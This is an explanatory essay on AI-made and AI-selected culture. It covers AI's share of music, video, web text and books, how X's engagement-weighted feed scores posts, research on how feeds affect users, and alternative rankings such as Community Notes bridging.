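# Culture produced, curated and selected by AI systems

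## Culture as something that evolves, and how much of it AI now makes

Machine culture is culture that machines generate, pass on or select. When *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) took up the term, search engines and social media feeds had been selecting what people came across for years, and programs that write and draw had just reached the public. By late 2026, a person can watch a serial with no actors, selected by an app's software, and then ask a chatbot to explain the ending.

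Culture here covers far more than the arts. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, list values, practices, norms, symbols and tools, and report that some scholars think the concept is impossible to measure. Brinkmann and colleagues use a narrower definition from the study of cultural evolution, in which culture is information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from others by social transmission. This includes how to greet a stranger, when to plant maize, conspiracy theories and knock-knock jokes, as well as films and novels. It excludes what people inherit genetically or work out alone. Read strictly, it would also exclude a melody composed by a program, since no other person had it first. Brinkmann and colleagues count such things as culture anyway, and the melody would fit even the strict reading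 once one listener learned it from another.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Culture changes in a way that resembles the evolution of species, mainly through three processes that a lentil soup can illustrate.

Culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Variation happens when, for example, a cook runs out of cumin and uses smoked paprika, so that there are now two versions of her soup. Each version is a cultural variant, meaning any idea, practice, style, story or work that people can copy and that competes with others for attention. Transmission happens when she gives the new recipe to her brother over the phone, and he forgets the lemon. Copying between people usually loses information in this way, though a written card would have lost less. Selection happens when some variants spread while others die out. Over the next ten years, guests keep asking for the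 paprika version and nobody asks for the other, so the family ends up making only the paprika soup.

A soup recipe can spread because its cook has many dinner guests, even if other recipes are better. A good recipe can also disappear by chance, as when the only person who knows it dies without telling anyone. Change of this kind is called drift. Scholars still disagree about how closely cultural change resembles biological evolution, since cooks, unlike genes, often change things on purpose.

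A shock to any one of the processes can alter a whole society. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder arrived from China and changed what people could do in war (variation), the printing press changed how ideas travelled (transmission), and a new enthusiasm for classical models changed which art and ideas people preferred (selection). They claim that AI acts on all three processes at the same time.

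### What machines do in each process

Generative models are a source of variation. A generative model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of a large body of works and produces new works that fit them. A language model does this one fragment of a word at a time. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in small steps, steering towards a picture that matches the user's description. A language model asked for a soup that uses up half a cabbage and some miso may produce a recipe that exists nowhere else.

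Most of the culture AI makes is recombination. The stock example is the avocado-shaped armchair drawn by OpenAI's image model DALL·E. Much human invention is also recombination, but Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether systems that learn from human works can go beyond them. Systems that learn by trial and error clearly can. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that the program estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The decisions of professional players barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Part of the gain came from copying the machine, and part came from players who began to find moves that neither their predecessors nor AlphaGo had played.

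Go is the most successful case on record of machine-made variants entering human culture. But Go games have winners, so players can test whether a new way of playing is an improvement. Most culture has no comparable test, for example of whether a new ballad or funeral custom is better than the old one.

Chatbots transmit culture. A language model holds a large part of what people have written down, as a library does, and can answer questions about it, as a teacher does. Someone who forgets an ingredient in a family recipe can ask again at any hour. Researchers have also used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But models make different errors from people who copy from memory. They reproduce biases in their training text, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman and a doctor a man, and they handle languages with little written material badly. Brinkmann and colleagues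 warn that people from small language communities who let a model polish their prose may lose some of what made it distinctive.

Recommender systems are software that selects items for each user by predicting how the user will respond to them and ordering them accordingly. The two classic methods are content filtering and collaborative filtering. Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a user's history, so someone who has bought running shoes sees more running gear. Collaborative filtering doesn't use the items' attributes and instead looks for users with overlapping histories. If two people have watched the same films and played the same albums, the system offers one of them a book that the other liked. Neither method requires the software to understand the items. The choice of which response to predict matters a great deal, and most platforms have settled on engagement, meaning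 measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time.

Recommenders also suggest whom to follow, so they change who learns from whom. When Twitter (now X) introduced such suggestions, the users who were already most popular gained the most.

People also select AI systems, both by choosing among products and during training, when human raters compare a model's answers so that developers can shift the model towards the ones the raters prefer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. One system can produce, curate and select in a single answer, as an assistant does when it reads forty soup recipes and writes out one.

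### Output and attention: the case of Deezer

A cultural variant influences nobody if nobody encounters it. Any figure for AI's share of output, the fraction of published culture that AI made, therefore needs to be accompanied by its share of attention, the fraction of what people watch, read or hear that AI made. The two can be very different.

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes figures on how much AI-generated music is uploaded and how much is played. Since January 2025 it has run software that detects traces, mostly inaudible to people, that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. The software initially found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around a tenth of uploads. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives a count of almost 75,000 a day by April 2026. Its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new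 music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day in June, which was more than half of new uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% for the whole catalogue. Usually, the uploaders have automated accounts play their own tracks to collect royalties.

Fully AI-made tracks get 1% to 3% of all streams on Deezer. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, the remaining 15% would be people actually listening, which is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, or about one in 670 to one in 220.

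That range is less certain than it looks. The 1 to 3% describes 2026, while the 85% describes 2025. "Up to 85%" is a ceiling, so the genuine share could be higher. The April release gives a second fraud figure, up to 70%, which would double the range to between 0.3% and 0.9%. Uploads and streams are also hard to compare, because uploads count one day's arrivals while streams are spread over decades of recordings. Even new music by people would therefore take a smaller share of streams than of uploads.

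Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists. Its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports more than 42 million such exclusions between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer says this exclusion is why listening is so low. The 1 to 3% share of listening is therefore weak evidence of what listeners would play if the software ranked these tracks like any others.

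Deezer has also licensed its detection tool to other companies since January 2026, so it gains from evidence that there is a flood of AI music and that its tool can filter it out. Deezer itself reports that the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The tool covers only fully AI-generated music, so tracks that a musician made with some help from AI mostly go uncounted. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that these tracks remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

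Playlists that people bring to Deezer from other services hint at what happens without the exclusion. Of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought. In a survey that Deezer (2026) commissioned from Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different, and one track in a library of hundreds is a low threshold, but the figures suggest that AI music reaches many listeners, most of whom have not noticed.

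### Video, web pages and books

No platform publishes comparable figures for video, so estimates start from either what is produced or what reaches viewers. *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts production at about 6.2 billion AI videos a year or more. The estimate combines a 54-day crawl of the public feed of OpenAI's video service Sora, monitoring of a live counter on the website of another company, HeyGen, and totals disclosed by six other providers. Sora and HeyGen, the two measured sources, account for only about 133 million of these videos, while the disclosed total for Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion. The figure includes every video that users generated, even failed attempts and clips that never left a user's own account, so it is a rough upper limit on how many videos from these services reached anybody.

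Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, reports that Kapwing opened new accounts and classed 59% of the videos in TikTok's main feed as "slop" (low-quality AI content made in bulk), roughly three times the rate on YouTube. Kapwing sells video-editing software and has an interest in the subject, and classing a video as slop is partly a matter of judgement. The test also covers only what TikTok shows new users, whose accounts have no history to base recommendations on. Long-time users may see much more slop or much less.

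Micro-dramas are serials made for the phone, with episodes that last a minute or two. *生成式AI入侵，被喂食“泔水”的人开始抵抗* (洄野, 2026), an article for the news site Phoenix, reports that China's national broadcasting regulator counted 430,000 new ones in the first eight months of 2026, more than 90% of them AI productions. Only 0.47% of AI dramas in the first half of the year passed 100 million plays, and fewer than 1.3% reached the 50 million that the trade treats as break-even, so nearly all of them lose money. Even so, the research firm DataEye put the number of people in China who watch AI dramas and AI-animated comics at more than 600 million. Unlike on Deezer, AI's share of attention here cannot be small, although the regulator's figures do not include it.

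The best measurement of AI's share of any medium is for text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran the pages through AI detectors, programs that estimate from patterns of wording whether a model wrote a text. Detectors err in both directions. Almost no AI text existed online before 2022, so the researchers counted any page from those years that a detector flagged as a false alarm. They also tested the detectors on texts of known origin to find out how much AI text they miss. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Since early 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from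 4.6 in the two years before.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Its share is 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the long tail of small firms, clubs and personal sites. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English, 17.0% for pages with no English, and near 6% for government and university sites. Links are at best a rough guide to readership, but the pattern suggests that AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read on the web than of its pages. The study doesn't cover pages behind logins or inside apps, which excludes most of the large social platforms, and it leaves out texts shorter than 500 characters. Its main detector detected only 36% of the AI texts in the non-English test set, so the estimates for other languages depend heavily on the correction.

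*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), gives a much lower figure. It used the same archive and a closely related detector, and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. One reason for the gap is that Pew did not correct for AI pages the detector missed. But if a detector catches a little over 70% of AI text, 10% flagged implies about 14%, still far below 33%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the threshold each team set for calling a page AI. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5% of such pages in English. The other team's setting was therefore much more likely to label a page AI, and presumably caught more pages with light AI editing. Any single percentage for "the AI web" depends on how much editing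 counts.

Old pages also lower the overall share. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date.

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, ran every chapter through an AI-text detector, and matched the books to daily sales. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the novels. Those novels made up 12.1% of sales over their launch periods, and their share rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. None of the books included a statement on whether it contained AI text.

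The study covers one shop and one kind of fiction, and it records purchases rather than reading. It also dropped titles that never climbed above about 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, so it misses the books nobody bought and probably understates AI's share of output. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that titles containing AI text made up more than half of Amazon's releases in 2025, with the warning that detectors vary sharply in accuracy depending on how the text was produced.

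Amazon lists the novels alongside other books without labelling them, and their share of sales is about three-fifths of their share of the catalogue. Deezer hides its AI tracks, and their share of streams is at most a seventeenth of their peak share of uploads. The two markets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and many of the novels may include a good deal of human work. Still, a difference this large makes it hard to treat low attention as proof that people do not want what AI makes.

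### Why people disagree about it

In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues left open the main question of whether machines that create will draw more people into creative work or crowd them out of it. Those who expect enrichment point to tools that let people without money or training make films and songs. They also point to readers, who may benefit from more choice and lower prices, as Chakrabarty and colleagues grant. Others doubt that human creators can keep earning a living against such a volume of AI work. Some expect a worse outcome, in which people slowly lose influence over culture as machines take over making it, passing it on and choosing it, without anyone having decided that they should. Both camps can cite Deezer, either as evidence that listeners barely play AI music or as evidence that a company had to step in to keep it that way.

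## Engagement as a stand-in for what people value

Ranking by engagement assumes that people want more of whatever they reply to, share or linger over. X (formerly Twitter) is useful for examining this assumption because it has published its ranking code and some of the numbers the code uses.

### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens X, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular person is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

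score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The documentation reproduced in *x algorithm* gives the same formula in shorthand, Σ (weight × P(action)). The software then adjusts the scores, for example by multiplying those of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowering the scores of every post after the first from the same author. About 35 posts then appear on the screen.

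Twitter first published weights in 2023. A like counted 0.5 and a repost 1, while a reply counted 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Suppose that two posts about lentil soup compete for a place in a woman's feed. One is a careful recipe that she would be glad to have. The other declares that anybody who puts cumin in lentil soup should stay out of kitchens, and she would very much like to answer it. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

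| Action | Weight | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Repost | 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.08 |
| Total | | | 0.325 | | 1.10 |

The insult scores more than three times as high, although she is fifteen times likelier to like the recipe.

*What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, puts the 2023 weight of a reply at 27 reposts, twice the figure above. The figures probably differ because Twitter revised the file once after releasing it, a change noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. X released new code, built on the design of its Grok language model, on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm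 source code drops*. That release left unclear how the software weighed different kinds of content, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X published the weights in August 2026 as part of a much larger release, according to TechCrunch coverage reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't check that the published code is the code X runs.

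*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the August weights that Business Insider extracted: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and still 0.5 for a like. With these weights, the insult beats the recipe by only 0.42 to 0.24. If there is also a 2% chance that the woman copies the recipe's link to send to her brother, the recipe gains 0.4 points and outscores the insult.

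The table also leaves out the negative predictions. X subtracts points for the chance that a reader will mute the author, report the post or mark it "not interested". The last of these had a weight of -43.2 in August, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model. At that weight, a 1% chance that the woman marks the insult "not interested" would wipe out its whole score. The 2023 formula also penalised negative feedback heavily, so neither version simply rewards outrage.

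Each weight multiplies a prediction about a single reader, and the formula doesn't include the number of likes or replies a post has already received. People often misread the weights as meaning that one reply cancels out ten likes. Part of a large weight makes up for how rare the action is, since people like posts far more often than they copy links.

### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. Suppose a library wants to stock the books its readers value, and measures value by how long each book stays on loan. Long novels that readers don't finish would score well, and the library would gradually fill up with them.

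Replying to a post and valuing it may well go together most of the time, but predicted replies can still be a poor guide to value at the top of a ranking. A feed picks the few dozen posts with the highest predictions out of thousands, and posts that provoke replies for other reasons are concentrated there. Authors also notice which posts get shown and start asking questions they don't care about or making deliberate mistakes, which further weakens the link between replies and value. X seems to have met this problem. Mick reports that by early December 2026 the code could label posts that fish for replies and then leave predicted replies out of their score, though he couldn't confirm that X had switched this on.

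Critics of engagement ranking often conflate three claims about what engagement fails to measure. Engagement may differ from satisfaction, meaning whether people are glad to have seen a post and want more like it. It may differ from people's considered values, meaning what they think matters when they reflect. And it may differ from the social good, which includes effects on people who never see the post. A woman can enjoy an evening of posts about celebrity divorces and still believe she is wasting her life. A man who despises his neighbours, even on reflection, could have a feed that pleases him, matches his values and makes his town a worse place to live. Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others.

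### Two selves, one record of clicks

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have modelled how engagement and satisfaction can diverge. In their model, a platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive self, which takes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a reflective self, which considers whether the item is worth the time. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive self may then keep scrolling long after the reflective self would have stopped.

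A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the platform can't tell from the number of videos people watch whether they benefited. A carpenter and her brother each watch ten short videos one evening, so the platform logs ten videos for each of them. Every video takes up time they could have spent on something worth 2 points. Hers are about joinery and are worth 3 points each, so she ends the evening 10 points ahead. His first video is worth 6 points and the other nine are worth 1 each, so he gains 4 points on the first, loses 9 on the rest, and ends 5 behind.

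Now suppose the platform makes the brother's videos steadily harder to put down. He loses a point for each video after the first, so he is ahead after four and breaks even after five. Once he can foresee watching six in an evening, his reflective self deletes the app. Each change would have looked like a success in the platform's figures until the one that made him leave. Better videos would also have lengthened his evenings, and the early figures would have looked the same. So whether a rise in engagement is good depends on its cause, which the log does not record.

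The model establishes that a well-meaning platform could go wrong in this way. It can't tell anyone how often platforms do.

### What users say about the posts they get

Measuring the gap between what people engage with and what they value requires asking them. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

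Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the algorithm's picks, by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect). They reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions the survey covered. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back.

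When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, users preferred the algorithm's posts overall by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological set by 0.18 standard deviations. So the study doesn't support the common complaint that people dislike what algorithms show them. But the algorithm looks unimpressive, because a ranking built on many predictions about each reader barely beat the latest ten posts from accounts the reader followed. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that the algorithm increases the time people spend on the platform. Re-sorting the same posts by stated preference reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but partisanship fell mostly because readers saw fewer posts from the other political side.

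The sample was young and leaned Democratic, and each person rated only the top of the feed. The data also come from a time when Twitter's formula weighted replies much more heavily than X's does now, so the exact percentages probably don't apply in 2026.

Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the claim about considered values. They surveyed 715 X users on 19 values, from humility to hedonism, using a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to engagement, because they found that users interact more with content they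 disagree with.

The Stanford study shows the direction of this effect but not its size. Part of the effect could also arise because the "For You" feed adds posts from strangers, and almost any selection of strangers will match a person's values less well than accounts she picked herself. Engagement ranking may still make the mismatch worse, but comparing the two feeds can't show by how much. In separate experiments, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by the values users chose looked very different from their existing engagement-ranked feeds.

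### Whether the feed changes people's opinions

Neither of these studies followed people long enough to see whether a feed changes what they think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did, in an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers paid active American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the experiment, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

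Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

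The mix of posts in the feed may explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts by news organisations 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often. It promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched it on also began to follow more accounts of conservative activists.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics. The researchers infer that the algorithm's influence outlasts its use, because someone who has started following an activist still sees that activist's posts in a chronological feed. The experiment did not observe this persistence, since no participant switched the algorithm on during the study and then off again. Much of the coverage reports it as an observation anyway. The University of St. Gallen, in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), says that users went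 on following the activists with the algorithm off. The best support for the inference comes from the accounts people followed. After seven weeks of the algorithm, a person's chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched to it.

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people, all of whom had earlier rejected the default feed. They were older and more educated than the other participants. Reweighting the sample for such differences barely changed the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey measured. The study tested X's whole algorithm as it stood in 2023, so its results don't show how much of the political tilt came from the engagement weights. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. They also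 cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over a period of up to three months. Other studies of Meta's platforms found that large amounts of like-minded content also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

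Gauthier and colleagues reply that switching a feed off differs from switching it on. Someone who makes friends through a dating agency keeps them after cancelling the subscription, and a feed's effects may persist in the same way. The team's results on X support this, since switching the feed on had an effect but switching it off produced a null result. This weakens the 2020 studies as evidence that feeds don't change opinions, but it doesn't show that Facebook's feed ever changed anyone's. X had a different owner and a different mix of content, and the two experiments were three years apart. A fair test on Facebook would need people who had never used its algorithmic feed, and few such users can remain.

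None of these experiments could detect effects on people outside the sample. Milli and colleagues point out that if a ranking rewards anger, people learn to write angrier posts, which also appear in chronological feeds. Both groups in an experiment would then be reading posts that the algorithm had helped to shape, so the comparison would understate its influence. This could matter more for culture than any shift in one reader's views, because selection would have changed which variants people make. This effect is also very hard to test, since no researcher can randomise a whole platform.

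### The defence of engagement

Defenders of engagement data usually say that it is cheap and that it accurately reflects what people value. It is plainly cheap, since platforms record billions of actions at almost no cost, while surveys are slow and most people ignore them. Milli and colleagues criticise what engagement-based ranking promotes, but they don't propose dropping engagement, because it carries real information about what people like.

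The argument that behavior is a more honest guide than stated preferences also has some merit. People who say they want documentaries may watch baking competitions instead, and people surveyed about 19 noble-sounding values may describe the person they would like to be. On this view, self-flattery explains part of the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found. The two-selves model assumes instead that the reflective self is right about what is good for someone, but some people are simply too strict with themselves when they reflect. The harm to users may also be smaller than critics suppose. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction.

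But a click shows only what someone did. The woman in the soup example replies to the insult, and she may sincerely wish she had never seen it. Self-flattery also explains Milli's results less well than Epstein's, because Milli's participants judged particular posts they had just read. Some engagement also doesn't come from people. A system that counted the fraudulent plays on Deezer as genuine would have recommended the AI tracks to real listeners.

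Even if people's behaviour reflected what they value, a platform would still have to decide how much each kind of behaviour counts. Twitter's weight for a reply seems to have dropped from 27 to 13.5 soon after its release in 2023, and by August 2026 X had set it to 5. Part of such a change may be a technical correction for how often people reply, but the rest is someone's opinion about how much a reply is worth. Changing the weight reorders a reader's feed even if the reader's behaviour stays the same.

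## Ranking by something other than engagement

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is to sort posts by time. The software doesn't have to predict anything, and nobody has to decide how much a reply should count. But anyone who posts every twenty minutes stays near the top, and good posts move down the feed while the people who would read them are asleep.

People also spend less time on chronological feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. It reports that in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the nearly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds already had junk filters,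 so some of that rise probably came from losing the filters rather than from losing engagement ranking.

### Quality scores and surveys

A quality score rates an item and is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, from a model trained on their ratings, or from a rule such as marking down pages that repost other people's work. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook stopped using several quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, to rank the feeds of a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. So a short test of engagement can mislead a platform even about its own commercial interests.

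The weakness of quality scores is that somebody has to decide what counts as quality. Tabloid television has devoted viewers, and a company that gives low scores to similar material online is making a judgement of taste on their behalf.

Platforms can also survey their users. They ask a small random sample whether a particular post was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One of them reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does.

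Survey wording also affects the answers. Most people pick four or five on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting what it already wanted to demote. Surveys can still work, though. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

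### Letting users write the rules

Some researchers want software to rank posts by the values users state. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user sets a slider between −1 and 1 for each value, and the software multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds the results. Suppose the woman with the lentil soup posts in her feed sets "tradition" to 0.5, "caring" to 1 and "power" to −1. A post about a grandmother's soup that scores 5 for tradition and 2 for caring gets 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 4.5 points. An insult that scores 3 for power gets −3.

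The researchers showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed, one of them ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants identified that version 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves, and the rate was 73% for those who moved one slider and about 62% for those who moved more. The experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values, which is much easier to achieve than making them better off.

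Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, lets anyone build a feed that others can subscribe to. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them, along with two developers of feed-building tools. Most of the feeds select posts by matching keywords or hashtags. Their creators are unpaid hobbyists who get little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed data on user behaviour, so they can't easily compete with a big platform at personalisation, though many don't seem to want to. Several interviewees run feeds for fan art, literary fandom or games, and see themselves as community hosts.

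People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe their ideal feed in their own words. An AI model then interviewed some of them and raised cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light-hearted jokes. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% preferred the one from their first description. People who revised their descriptions without the interviewer split about evenly between the two feeds.

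A larger obstacle is that few people use the controls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that only a few percent of users do on most platforms, not counting the choice of whom to follow. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The default therefore has a large effect on what people see, even when they can change it.

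### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging favours items that get approval from people who usually disagree. Its largest working example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

The software has to separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to one camp. It does so by predicting every rating with the same sum:

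predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean measures how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term measures how generous this rater is. The viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for approval that comes from a shared outlook. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. X publishes a note when this term reaches 0.40.

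According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the software learns whatever viewpoints best explain people's ratings. Nobody tells it who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all the numbers together to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a small penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that this penalty is five times heavier on rater and note terms than on viewpoints. When shared outlook and real helpfulness explain a note's popularity equally well, the model therefore tends to attribute the popularity to shared outlook.

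Suppose a viral post claims that a mayor has banned lentil soup from school canteens. One proposed note reads "The mayor's enemies are lying again". Another links to this month's canteen menu, which has lentil soup on Tuesdays. Eighty supporters of the mayor and 20 opponents rate both notes. All the supporters rate the first note helpful, and all the opponents rate it unhelpful. In each group, 40% rate the menu note helpful and 60% rate it somewhat helpful. To simplify the arithmetic, let the overall mean be 0.2, the rater terms zero, and the viewpoints +1 for supporters and −1 for opponents.

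| | "Lying again" note | Menu note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 80 supporters | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from 20 opponents | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plain average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Published (0.40 or more)? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1.0 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for opponents, which matches their ratings exactly. A simple vote would have published the partisan note because the mayor's supporters outnumber the opponents. In the model, recruiting another thousand supporters would leave that note's term at 0.30.

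### How bridging fails

The formula accounts for only one kind of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted it to 212.9 million public ratings and found that adding a second line of disagreement improves its predictions. The first line is left against right. The second, which is largely independent of the first, is interpreted as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divide people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. X's model treats the latter as less appealing and doesn't record that one group likes them. It also can't credit a note for winning over both people who trust the health ministry and people who don't if they vote the same way. *Two Fault Lines* leaves open whether X should publish more of the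 notes that split people on trust.

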